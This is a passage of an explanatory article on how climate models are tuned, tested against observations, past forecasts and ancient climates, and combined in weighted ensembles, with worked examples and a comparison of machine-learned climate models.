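Suppose a group thinks the real climate sensitivity is equally likely to be near 3 °C or near 5 °C. They judge that the observed warming would be three times as probable if the sensitivity were near 3 °C. The odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, and the group tunes its model to 3 °C. A reader then sees that the model reproduces the observed warming, takes this as fresh support, and multiplies the odds by three again, which gives 9:1, or 90%. But the reader has counted the same warming twice, and the probability should still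 be 75%. It would rise to 90% only if an independent observation favoured 3 °C just as strongly.

The warming record counted as evidence only once in this example. Matching it is also weak evidence that the model's equations are right, since modellers may be able to adjust a flawed model until it matches.

The close fit of MPI-ESM1.2 to the warming record thus mainly shows that the tuning worked, and its sensitivity of 2.8 °C is not independent evidence that the real value is near 3 °C. Mauritsen and Roeckner anticipate this concern and reply that they were trying to match the warming record and used sensitivity only as a means to do so. This is only partly convincing, because in practice the group accepted or rejected versions of the model by their sensitivity, and they say the value of 3 °C reflected their collective experience in 2014 rather than a detailed calculation. Any average of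 model sensitivities that includes this one also includes that judgement.

Tuning a model to the warming record is still acceptable. Developers know how much the world has warmed, and they find it hard to ignore this when making choices. A group that tunes openly at least lets others see which data it used, so evaluators can test the model on other data, such as the climate of the last ice age or patterns of natural variability. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers could deliberately build versions with very high and very low sensitivity that all match the observed warming, and see which fail on past climates.

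*A caveat note on tuning* makes a more basic objection, based on experiments with a simplified climate model. It argues that tuning brings a model no closer to the true physics, does little to improve projections, and hampers later development by making errors in one component offset errors in another. It recommends flux correction, in which modellers add fixed artificial flows of heat or water to keep the simulated climate near the observed one. This takes fewer resources and is easier to see, though the paper presents its results as a pilot study for work with full models. Hourdin and colleagues accept part of the criticism, noting that when a model's errors offset each other, a better formula for one process can make the overall results worse, so developers may reject it.

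### History matching and machine-assisted tuning

Tuning by hand usually ends with one set of values, although many sets may fit about equally well. In history matching, modellers look for the values that observations rule out and keep the rest. They run the model perhaps a hundred times with different parameter values and fit an emulator to the results, in this case a statistical formula that also estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is. *Uncertainty quantification of dynamic earthquake rupture simulations*, which applies the method to earthquakes, gives the score by which researchers judge each set of values:

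I = |z − m| / √(σ_z² + σ_m² + σ_d²)

Here z is the observation and m is the emulator's prediction. The three terms under the root are the variances of the observational error, the emulator's error, and the model discrepancy, which is the error that would remain even with the best parameter values.

Suppose the observed value for absorbed sunlight is 240 W/m² and the emulator predicts 250 for some set of values. If the three standard deviations are 2, 1.5 and 2 W/m², the square root of the sum of their squares is 3.2 and the score is 3.1. A group that discards sets scoring above 3 will discard this one. If the group allows a discrepancy of 4 instead of 2, the score falls to 2.1 and the group keeps the set. The modellers then run the model again within the remaining region and repeat the process. If no sets remain, the model may have a structural error, or the modellers may have sampled too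 few sets of values.

A centre usually submits only one or two configurations of its model to CMIP. In *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections*, Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues (2023) used an automatic procedure to select configurations of one model and found several that agree with present-day observations but warm by different amounts. A centre that publishes only one of them hides that part of the uncertainty, even if its tuning was flawless.

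Groups working with ICON have adopted these methods. *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model* (Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues, 2025) applies them to its atmosphere component. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) compares a machine-learned formula for cloud droplets and ice with a conventional one. The study used history matching to set plausible parameter ranges and an optimisation algorithm to choose values within them. It tuned the model separately with each formula to make the comparison fair, but acknowledges that either might do better under a different tuning strategy. *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses emulators before calibration, to work out which observations are most informative about the parameters.

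The model discrepancy is the hardest term to set, and researchers disagree about how to handle it. The earthquake paper calls it essential, because leaving it out has led to overconfident predictions. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, argue that a generous allowance for discrepancy pulls the parameters towards values that compensate for the model's flaws. They exclude any observation that the model cannot reproduce with any parameter values, and calibrate on the rest. They tested this on an atmosphere model with 34 adjustable parameters, using only 100 runs. The method narrowed the spread of the results, and some of the new versions matched observations better than the default. Much of that improvement is in the kind of data they calibrated on, so it is weak evidence that the new versions are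 better in general.

Both positions can be right because finding good parameter values and predicting the future are different tasks. A group can leave the discrepancy out when choosing values and add it back when stating how uncertain a projection is. But excluding the observations a model reproduces poorly removes its worst errors from the score, so readers need to know which ones were excluded.

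Automatic tuning methods still depend on judgement, because modellers have to choose the targets, their weights and the tolerances. But they have to write these choices down as numbers, which makes the process easier to repeat and criticise than tuning by hand.

### What a good disclosure contains

Hourdin and colleagues asked centres to publish a document on their tuning for CMIP6 and link it to their data. It should describe the tuning of single parameterisations, of components and of the coupled model separately. For the components, it should state how the modellers weighted the overall climate against individual processes. For the coupled model, it should explain how they reached the energy balance and whether they needed a final adjustment after coupling. It should also state how far they used the observed warming, and report any adjustments to forcing or feedbacks and any parameters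 they had to push to the limit of their plausible range, since such parameters often point to a flaw in the equations.

They would also like centres to publish two or more versions of a model that differ only in tuning, so that users can see how much the tuning matters. This takes far more resources than publishing a document, because the centre has to rerun the experiments for each version.

The Hamburg case suggests that centres should also disclose the model versions they rejected. Mauritsen and Roeckner calculated how often sensitivities as high as 7 °C should occur if feedbacks varied at random between models, and found fewer very sensitive models in CMIP3 and CMIP5 than expected. The gap could be due to chance, but centres may also have discarded such models before outsiders saw them, as Mauritsen and Roeckner's own group had done. The two researchers could not tell how common this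 was.

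## Testing models against observations and past forecasts

Once a centre has tuned its model and run the common experiments, others can test how well it reproduces today's climate, recent trends and climates of the distant past. They also check how accurate old forecasts were.

### Scoring the present climate

The most common test compares the average climate that a model simulates for recent decades with measurements. Evaluators summarise the difference with metrics such as the bias, which is the average error, and the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. A model that is 2 °C too warm over half the planet and 2 °C too cold over the other half has zero bias but a root-mean-square error of 2 °C. Evaluators therefore use several metrics, including one for whether a seasonal peak comes in the right month. They don't compare individual years of the historical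 run with observations, because a coupled model produces El Niño events at different times from the real ones.

Until recently, each centre mostly evaluated its own model. The results often came too late for assessments, were scattered across many papers and relied on different methods. For CMIP7, an international team has built software that evaluates every model in the same way, described in *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026). Computers at the nodes of the shared archive compare new output with reference datasets and post the results on a public website. Centres can also run the software themselves before they publish. The software covers the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice, land, the wider Earth system and climate impacts, with diagnostics such as soil carbon and the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation. It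 also calculates climate sensitivity, which has no observed value for comparison.

The software converts some results into scores between 0 and 1, but Hoffman and colleagues say that these are not meant to separate good models from bad ones. In one of their examples, the Australian model ACCESS-ESM1-5, global plant growth peaks at about the right time of year, but the seasonal swing is too small. In the tropics, the model has too much growth and the timing is worse. A single global score would hide these tropical errors, so a user who studies tropical forests needs the regional maps.

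The choice of diagnostics also involved judgement. The team surveyed modellers and data providers, who sent 53 responses, and kept the diagnostics that existing software packages could compute. It dropped ocean heat content because none of the packages had code for it, although the ocean absorbs most of the energy from the planet's imbalance. The first version uses only monthly averages, so it reveals little about how well models simulate storms or heatwaves. Most diagnostics ignore the uncertainty of the observations, and the software does not yet account for the climate's chance fluctuations, so small differences in score may be meaningless.

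Hoffman and colleagues doubt that a centre could tune its model to do well on every diagnostic, because there are many of them and the reference datasets disagree with each other. A centre could still tune its model to a few prominent diagnostics.

### Old forecasts

Modellers cannot have tuned a model to events that happened after they published its projections. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested projections of global temperature published from 1970 onwards. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and the forcing behind them, and added the projections from the IPCC's first three reports, for a total of 17. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication until it ended or until the end of 2017, whichever came first. They called a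 projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero.

By this standard, 10 of the 17 projections matched the observed rate of warming. Four had too much warming and three too little. But a projection can also fail because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly. The researchers therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

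implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human forcing, and 3.7 W/m² is the forcing they used for a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988. Their middle scenario, which they thought the most plausible, overestimated the later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mainly because the scenario had too much methane and too many halocarbons (gases such as CFCs). After adjusting for this, the projection still had roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54/1.27), which is within the margin of error. Part of this remaining difference arises because the models report air temperature everywhere, while the records use water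 temperature over the ocean, which makes the models' trends look about 7% too high.

The correction makes the test fairer but also easier to pass, because estimates of the real forcing are uncertain and this widens the confidence intervals. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 both with and without the correction, so the correction made more projections consistent with observations without raising average skill.

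Some early projections matched the observed warming partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to a forcing at once. This ignores the heat that the ocean absorbs, so the projected warming was too fast. The models also left out every human influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors roughly cancelled. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection scores 0.84 on warming over time but only 0.51 on warming per unit of forcing. RealClimate calls the accuracy of J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection "somewhat fortuitous".

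The study is still good evidence that climate scientists understood the main cause of warming early on. In the 1970s many people thought the world had been cooling for decades, yet most of these projections got the sign and rough size of the temperature change right. However, many came from simple energy balance models that simulate little except global temperature, so their success is almost no evidence that models can predict rainfall or regional change. The forcing over the period tested was also much smaller than the forcing expected by 2100.

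There has been less time to test newer models. RealClimate updates its *Model-Observation Comparisons* every year and reported that adding the 2025 data changed the basic picture little. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, earlier generations of models match the warming rate since 1970 better, while the newest match the last two decades better. The post concludes that it is probably too early to tell whether the recent acceleration in warming will last.

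### Past climates

Past climates let evaluators test models on changes much larger than those of the last century. At the peak of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the planet was roughly 6 °C colder, carbon dioxide was far lower, and ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. Modellers set the greenhouse gases, ice sheets and Earth's orbit to match that period, run the model until it settles, and compare the result with indirect evidence such as the chemistry of shells in seabed sediments.

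The same evidence gives an estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the total forcing, counting the ice sheets, was −8 W/m² and the cooling was 6 °C. The climate was close to steady, so N is about zero and λ is −8/6, or −1.3 W/m² per degree. This gives a sensitivity of about 2.9 °C. A cooling of 5 °C would give 2.5 °C, and a cooling of 7 °C would give 3.4 °C. Uncertainty in the forcing widens the range further.

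An ice age is a useful test of whether a model is too sensitive, because such a model should cool too much. The test is limited because feedbacks in a colder world may differ from those in a warmer one. Sea ice reaches further towards the equator, for example, and clouds may respond differently. Warmer periods avoid some of this difficulty but often test something else. Six thousand years ago, greenhouse gas levels were close to pre-industrial levels, and the main difference was how the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight over the seasons and latitudes. Reproducing that climate is better evidence that a model responds well to a shift in the pattern of heating than that it responds well to carbon dioxide.

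### Trends that models miss

Since about 1980 the western tropical Pacific has warmed clearly, while the eastern tropical Pacific and parts of the Southern Ocean have warmed little or cooled. Most coupled models simulate more warming in the latter two regions than has been observed. One of the four research questions for CMIP's current phase is how tropical and higher-latitude ocean temperatures evolve together.

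The pattern of warming affects clouds. Air rises over the warm western Pacific and heats the upper atmosphere across the tropics. Over the cooler eastern Pacific, this puts warm air above cool air, which traps moisture near the surface and favours low clouds that reflect sunlight. While the west warms faster than the east, the planet therefore loses more energy per degree of warming than it would if both warmed equally. If the east catches up later, some of those clouds will disappear and the planet will lose less energy per degree of warming.

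This affects estimates of sensitivity inferred from the historical record. With an imbalance of 0.8 W/m², a warming of 1.3 °C and a forcing of 2.75 W/m², the middle of the AR6 range, λ is (0.8 − 2.75)/1.3, or −1.5 W/m² per °C, and the sensitivity would be 2.6 °C. But if the damping weakens by 0.5 W/m² per °C as the pattern changes, λ becomes −1.0 and the sensitivity is 3.9 °C, with the same historical data. To estimate such a change, modellers can use the compulsory atmosphere-only run to calculate λ under the observed pattern and compare it with λ in the same model's quadrupling run, where the model produces its own pattern.

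Researchers have not settled why the models miss the pattern. The observed pattern could be a chance fluctuation that will reverse, or an effect of something missing from the models' inputs, such as ice-sheet meltwater. The models may also respond wrongly to greenhouse gases in these regions. If the pattern is due to chance, the long-run projections may be sound, and the historical record makes the climate look less sensitive than it is. If the models' response is wrong, the east may stay cool for longer, which would mean less global warming in the coming decades and different rainfall in many places. Using the models' patterns to adjust the historical estimate upwards assumes that the models are right about the future although they are wrong about the recent past.

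Hoffman and colleagues note that CMIP models also systematically underestimate how much sea ice the Arctic loses per degree of global warming, and that very few simulate both a plausible loss of ice and a plausible warming since satellite measurements began. A model can lose the right amount of ice by warming too much, so the evaluation software divides the loss of ice by the warming.

### Machine-learned climate models

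Some groups now train neural networks on weather records, or on the output of physical models, to simulate the climate. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports that such models run about 100 times as fast as physical ones. The neural networks are harder to trust outside the conditions of their training data, because most of them do not solve the physical equations. RealClimate points out that weather forecasters have 45 years of skilful predictions to learn from, and that new weather mostly resembles old weather, whereas the climate of 2100 will not closely resemble past conditions.

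AIMIP, the first intercomparison of these models, copies the design of AMIP, the atmosphere-only exercise with which climate model intercomparison began. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models from six groups. Each group trained its models on data from 1979 to 2014 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. The groups then simulated 1979 to 2024 from observed sea temperatures and sea ice, so the last ten years served as a test. One group used training data up to mid-2016, which may have helped it slightly. The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input because it rises so steadily that a neural network can infer the date from it and memorise when particular events, such as large El Niños, happened.

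Most of the models had smaller errors in average climate than CM4, the only physical model in the comparison. But they had an advantage, because the groups had trained them on the dataset used to measure the errors, and nobody had tuned CM4 to it. The organisers also asked for runs with the sea uniformly 2 °C and 4 °C warmer. There are no observations to check these runs against, but physical models and theory lead scientists to expect more warming over land than over the sea.

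| Models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a uniformly warmer sea |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | Fairly close to the record | Land warms more than the sea, much as in CM4 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Fairly close to the record | Warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle, MD-1.5 | Too little | Sea warms too little and land cools |

The three models in the last row failed both tests. The two ArchesWeather models passed the ten-year test but still missed the extra warming over land. Testing on ten years of unseen data can therefore rule out some models, but it is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a much warmer world. Henn and colleagues found that the way each group filled in sea temperatures over land, where there are none, did not fully explain the differences. They call the ability of these models to provide guidance on unseen conditions a work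 in progress.

NeuralGCM combines a neural network with a conventional solver for the equations of air flow, which may help it perform outside its training range. But DLESyM does about as well with neural networks alone, so eight models are too few to show which design is better.

Other researchers have found similar limits with different tests. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* reports that existing versions of ACE, the model of the Allen Institute for AI, fail when sea temperature and carbon dioxide do not match, as when modellers warm the sea but leave the gas unchanged. Training on many combinations of the two solved this. Weather records do not contain such combinations, so the training data must come from physical models, whose errors the network can inherit. Clark (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, coupled a version of ACE to a simple ocean and quadrupled the carbon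 dioxide. The model reached the correct final climate, but its atmosphere warmed too fast because it did not conserve energy, an error that a test of the final climate alone would have missed.

A new method should also beat a simple one. Sustainable Brands' *With AI, Less Is More When It Comes to Climate Prediction* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that compared a deep-learning emulator with linear pattern scaling, an older technique that assumes the change in each place is proportional to global warming. Linear pattern scaling did better on nearly everything the researchers tested, including temperature and rainfall.

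### How good scores can mislead

High scores for present-day climate are weaker evidence about a model's projections than they seem. Across CMIP models, analysts have generally found only a weak correlation between a model's skill on present-day averages and the warming it projects. One reason is that groups tune their models until the averages look right, and versions that match equally well can warm by different amounts. Another is that projections depend on how the climate changes under a forcing, and present-day averages describe only its current state.

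Machine-learned models show the same gap. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested a neural network model of the ocean on the climate of 6,000 years ago, using a physical model's simulation as the reference. The network reproduced the large-scale patterns but struggled with interactions deep in the ocean. Further training that lowered its mean squared error did not guarantee better results on the past climate. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) likewise notes that a lower error in weather forecasts over a few days does not ensure a more accurate response to forcing.

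Evaluators can reduce the problem by scoring processes and changes, such as the loss of sea ice per degree of warming, instead of averages. They can also look for present-day measurements that correlate with projected change, known as emergent constraints. To test a scoring method, they can use a perfect-model test, which treats one model as reality.

Poor scores are often easier to interpret than good ones. If a model simulates no summer sea ice in the Arctic today, planners cannot use it to predict when the ice will disappear, however well it scores on other tests.

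## Combining models that are not independent

After testing the models, analysts still have dozens of different projections, but most users want one estimate with a range. The simplest way to get one is to average all the models with equal weight, which climate scientists call model democracy. In his 2018 RealClimate post *Model Independence Day*, Gavin Schmidt notes that IPCC reports had used this method almost uniformly, although nobody thought it was the best possible one. One of its main weaknesses is that many of the models are related.

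### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Averaging helps because models make different errors. If one model has too much rain in a region and another has too little, the errors partly cancel. Schmidt reports that the average of all the models generally scores better than any single model across a range of measures.

If the models' errors were independent and centred on zero, the typical error of an average of n models would be a single model's typical error divided by √n, so averaging 100 models would reduce the error to a tenth. In practice, the improvement stops after 10 or 15 models.

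Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, list four assumptions behind model democracy, none of which strictly holds: the models are reasonably independent, they are equally plausible, they are scattered around reality, and their spread represents the real uncertainty.

The last one fails because CMIP is an "ensemble of opportunity", made up of the models that centres volunteer. Its spread could be too wide if some models are clearly unrealistic, or too narrow if all of them lack the same process. Knutti and colleagues write that nobody knows which is the case, and that the answer may differ between variables and regions.

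### Two ways to read an ensemble

Analysts can relate a set of models to the real climate in two ways. In the "truth-plus-error" interpretation, each model is the truth plus its own random error, so the models' average approaches the truth as more are added. In the other interpretation, the models and the real climate are all draws from the same distribution, so the truth is as likely as any one model to be near the edge of the models' range.

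The choice of interpretation strongly affects the stated uncertainty. Suppose 25 models give climate sensitivities that average 3.5 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If each model equals the truth plus an independent error, the standard error of the average is 1/√25, or 0.2 °C, and the 95% range is about 3.1 to 3.9 °C. If the truth is one more draw from the same distribution as the models, the range is about 1.5 to 5.5 °C. Adding models keeps narrowing the first range but hardly changes the second.

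The evidence reviewed in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) favours the second reading. The average of the CMIP3 models did not appear to converge on the observations as analysts added models. The average also fluctuates much less from year to year than the real climate, whereas a single model fluctuates by a realistic amount. This is expected because even a perfect model would not produce El Niño in the same years as the real Pacific. Over short periods, the observed record behaves like one more run of such a model.

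The second reading also explains why averaging more models soon brings little improvement. Let σ² be the variance of the common distribution. The difference between a single model and the truth has variance 2σ², because both are draws from that distribution. The difference between the average of n models and the truth has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), so averaging can remove at most half of the mean squared error. Averaging 10 models reduces it to 55% of a single model's, and averaging 15 reduces it to 53%.

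The second reading is still only an approximation. If every model leaves out ice-sheet meltwater, for instance, the real climate may lie outside the distribution the models were drawn from.

### How many models an ensemble is worth

Analysts can express the effect of dependence as the number of independent models that would give an equally accurate average. If all the errors have the same variance and every pair of models has an error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

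n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 30 models have a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of independent models is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 3. Doubling the ensemble to 60 models raises this number only to 3.2, and no number of models can raise it above 1/ρ, which here is 3.3. Adding one model with a new treatment of clouds, whose errors differ from the others', can therefore improve the average more than adding 30 variants of existing models.

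A positive correlation between two models' errors does not by itself show that the models are related. Abramowitz and colleagues note that if the truth is one more draw from the same distribution as the models, the errors of two models that share nothing should still have a correlation of 0.5, because both errors include the real climate's departure from the average of that distribution. The effective number of models then cannot exceed 2, even if no models share code. To show that models are related, researchers have to look at the code, or at similarities in output between particular models.

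### Evidence of shared ancestry

Modelling groups share code because writing a whole climate model is expensive. Some run another centre's model with a few changes under a new name. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They relied on published literature because few groups make their source code public, and concentrated on the atmospheric part of each model, which simulates clouds. They identified 12 main families, and models in the same family often had similar climate properties.

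Sharing code can spread good ideas, but it does not necessarily favour the best models. In a 2022 draft, Kuma and colleagues expect code to spread more widely if it is open source or if a large consortium licenses it. They also cite an estimate that the 24 CMIP3 models were equivalent to about 8 independent models. That estimate is based on similarities in the models' errors and depends on how researchers measure similarity.

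Other researchers have compared the models' output to find which models are related. In 2011 Masson and Knutti grouped models by the patterns of temperature and rainfall in their control runs, and the groups largely matched what was known about shared components. A later study of CMIP5 found that sharing even one component, such as the ocean or the sea ice, made two models' results measurably closer.

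Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, grouped models into families using maps of air temperature and sea-level pressure averaged over 1905 to 2005. They ignored areas where most models agree, because similarity there is weak evidence of shared ancestry, and areas where chance fluctuations are large. They calculated the distance between every pair of runs. Models formed a family if they were closer to each other than to any outsider and if the typical distance between them was below a threshold. The researchers call the threshold subjective, and checked the resulting families against published descriptions of the models.

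The 37 model names examined in CMIP6 reduced to 19 independent groups, compared with 29 names and 20 groups in CMIP5. Five of the CMIP6 models (two versions of HadGEM3, UKESM1, KACE-1-0-G and ACCESS-CM2) contain the same atmosphere model from the UK Met Office.

Models with similar code do not always produce similar results. MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L share an atmosphere component, but their results differ more than those of most unrelated pairs. Conversely, models from two French centres had no atmosphere component in common, but their simulated climates were similar enough for the models to form a family. Merrifield and colleagues suggest that collaboration between the centres or similar ocean components could explain this.

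To give each family equal weight, the researchers picked one model at random from each and calculated the distribution of climate sensitivity, repeating this 10,000 times. The median fell by 0.43 °C to 3.44 °C in CMIP6 but by only 0.11 °C in CMIP5, which closed more than 60% of the gap between the two medians. The 95th percentile in CMIP6 stayed at about 5.4 °C because two of the most sensitive models had no close relatives. Counting related models separately therefore explains much of the rise in the median from CMIP5 to CMIP6, but not the highest values. The researchers emphasise that the grouping is not a judgement of a model's quality.

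### Weighting for independence and performance

An analyst who gives each family one vote still treats a model with serious errors like any other. Knutti and colleagues propose a formula that takes account of both problems. The weight of model i is

w_i = exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²))

D_i is the distance between model i and the observations, and S_ij is the distance between models i and j. The researchers measured both as root-mean-square differences in a few chosen variables. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how large a distance must be to count as large. After calculating all the weights, the analyst divides each by their total so that they add up to one.

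The numerator measures performance. It is 1 for a model that matches the observations exactly, 0.37 for a model at distance σ_D from them, and 0.02 at twice that distance. The denominator increases with the number of similar models in the ensemble. If no other model is nearby, every term in the sum is close to zero and the denominator is about 1. Two identical models each have a denominator of 2, so together they count as one. Likewise, if a centre submits 50 runs of one model, the runs together count as roughly one model.

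Consider four models with climate sensitivities of 2.5, 3.0, 5.0 and 5.2 °C, the last two of which are near-duplicates. The equal-weight average is 3.93 °C. If the duplicates share one vote, it is (2.5 + 3.0 + 5.1)/3, or 3.53 °C. Now suppose that the first two models match observations well, with a performance factor of 0.9, and the duplicates match poorly, with a factor of 0.4:

| Model | Sensitivity | Performance factor | Repetition | Weight | Share of total |
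|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 °C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 41% |
| B | 3.0 °C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 41% |
| C | 5.0 °C | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 9% |
| D | 5.2 °C | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 9% |

The weighted average is 3.18 °C, but it depends heavily on σ_D. Halving σ_D changes the performance factors to 0.66 and 0.03 and lowers the average to about 2.8 °C. Doubling it changes the factors to 0.97 and 0.80 and raises the average to about 3.4 °C. The models and observations are the same in each case, so the analyst needs a way to justify the value of σ_D.

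### Setting the constants with perfect-model tests

Knutti and colleagues chose σ_D with a perfect-model test. They treated one model as the real world and its simulated past as the observations. They weighted the other models by how well they matched that past, used the weighted models to predict the first model's future, and compared the prediction with what the first model simulated. They repeated this with each model in turn as the truth.

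Their test case was September Arctic sea ice. Small values of σ_D, which put most of the weight on a few models, gave the best correlation between predicted and simulated ice but made the predicted ranges too narrow. The 90% ranges contained the outcome in about 90% of the tests only when σ_D was at least 0.37, which became their standard value. The choice of σ_S mattered much less, because duplicate models were far closer to each other than the models were to the observations.

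The test can be too easy when the ensemble includes a model closely related to the one standing in for the truth. The related model will match that model's past and future unusually well, and real observations have no such counterpart. When the researchers repeated the test with one model per institution, the value rose to 0.57, which would make the projected ranges about 20% wider. They kept the lower value, arguing that the stricter test may be overly conservative because it forces the method to cover models with extreme behaviour. The wider ranges seem safer for a planner, since nobody knows whether the real climate resembles the models as closely as the models resemble each other.

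Weighting changed the sea ice projection considerably. Some models simulate almost no September ice today, while others simulate more ice in 2100 than satellites observe now. The researchers scored the models on average ice extent, its recent trend, monthly temperatures and temperature variability. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the weighted models lose nearly all September ice by 2100, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion. Weighting by the recent trend alone could exaggerate the loss, because some of the observed decline may be a natural fluctuation.

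In 2020, a group that included some of the same researchers applied the scheme to global temperature in CMIP6, where several unusually sensitive models had made weighting more urgent. When they tested it with the older CMIP5 models standing in for reality, the weighted projections were on average about 17% more skilful than the unweighted ones. Their measure of independence correctly grouped models known to be related. The weighted ensemble warmed less than the unweighted one because some of the fastest-warming models matched the observations poorly. Using an older generation makes the test less circular, but many CMIP6 models descend from CMIP5 models and may share their errors.

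Every perfect-model test is limited because, if all the models share an error, they will predict each other better than they predict the real climate. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore treat the test as necessary but not sufficient. A stronger test would use real data, for instance by predicting 2020 from observations up to 1990. Knutti and colleagues say this is rarely possible, mainly because early records are short and of poor quality and developers have already used the later data to build their models.

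### How weighting goes wrong

Weighting models can make a projection worse than averaging them equally. Suppose ten models have independent errors of equal size. Averaging them equally reduces the typical error to 0.32 of a single model's. If the analyst instead weights them by an irrelevant criterion, and one model gets half the weight while the other nine share the rest evenly, the typical error is 0.53 of a single model's. The analyst has lost much of the benefit of averaging and may also report a range that is too narrow.

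Schmidt thinks that researchers often score models on irrelevant measures. In hundreds of papers on CMIP3 and CMIP5, they picked a measure of skill that seemed important, set an arbitrary threshold and dropped the models below it. Few checked whether the measure was related to the quantity they were projecting. The result was almost always close to that of the full ensemble, as one would expect if the selection was effectively random.

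Knutti and colleagues argue that weighting models by an irrelevant measure does little harm in a large ensemble, because the weights are then random. They say scientists should worry just as much about leaving out weights when they know that poor models or multiple copies are distorting the result. This argument is stronger when the weights correct for copies than when they reflect performance. However, a large ensemble may contain only a few independent models, so random weights can matter more than the number of models suggests.

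Sea ice was also a favourable test case. Collins (2017), in the commentary *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, notes that the relevant model errors were already known to be strongly related to the projected ice loss. Rainfall is harder because the models have large errors in present-day rainfall, some shared by all of them, and their projections differ on whether some regions will become wetter or drier. Collins calls the proposed scheme a step forward "but not the final word".

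Even a relevant measure can fail if the analyst summarises it badly. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a study that picked the group of models whose combined surface temperatures best matched observations from 1956 to 2013. In perfect-model tests, a group chosen for its average temperatures also did well for the rest of the century, but a group chosen for its warming trend did not. The choice of models also depended on the observational dataset, even for surface temperature, which scientists measure relatively well.

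Performance weights can also favor a model because it was carefully tuned or because its errors cancel. Kuma and colleagues warn in a draft that models with more consistent physics may score worse.

Independence weights can also penalise models for improving, because models that converge on the real climate become more alike. Later versions of the scheme reduce this risk by measuring independence and performance with different variables. Merrifield and colleagues, for example, measure independence with maps of the absolute values of temperature and pressure, which modelling centres have not usually tuned.

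Knutti and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses weights also publish the unweighted results, explain the physical reasons for each measure, and repeat the analysis with other datasets, periods and measures. If the answer changes a lot, the weighting is probably too aggressive. They think equal weights may be safest when nobody knows which measures are relevant. Even then, an analyst can remove duplicates, because this requires no judgement about which models are best.

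### Choosing a subset instead

Many users cannot work with weights. A hydrologist who feeds climate output into a river model needs daily rainfall from individual runs, because averaging across models smooths out the storms. Regional modellers, who use global projections to drive finer simulations of one area, can usually run those simulations for only a few global models. These users select some models and drop the rest, which amounts to giving each model a weight of one or zero.

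For general purposes, such as best estimates in IPCC reports, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend using one model per institution. This "institutional democracy" requires no observations or choice of measures, and in CMIP5 it gave results similar to those of more elaborate methods. The analyst still has to remove near-copies submitted by different centres and keep models from the same centre that differ substantially. The rule becomes less reliable as more centres develop models together. In CMIP6, an analyst following it would count the Met Office atmosphere model more than once, because the Australian centre uses it too.

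Choosing only the best-performing models can give poor results. Merrifield and colleagues cite a study in which a subset chosen by performance ranking was sometimes worse than a random one at reproducing the average of the full ensemble. The best performers may be closely related, in which case running several gives little more information than running one. Selecting first for the widest spread of outcomes risks including unrealistic models, since these may be the source of the extreme projections.

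Merrifield and colleagues built ClimSIPS, a tool that finds the set of models with the best combined score for independence, performance and spread. The user sets the weight of each. The researchers tested it on sets of three to five CMIP6 models for summers in central Europe and winters in northern Europe. They scored performance on features that affect European climate, such as cloud cover and North Atlantic sea surface temperatures, and spread on the models' projected changes in temperature and rainfall by mid-century.

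The best set depends on the user's priorities, so the tool shows it for every balance of performance, independence and spread on a triangular chart. Users can then see whether a small change in priorities would lead to different models. An engineer testing a dam against the wettest plausible winter would give more weight to spread than a ministry that wants a central estimate would. An earlier study cited by Merrifield and colleagues found that independence matters more than performance when small sets have to reflect the range of the full ensemble.

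## Narrowing the range with emergent constraints

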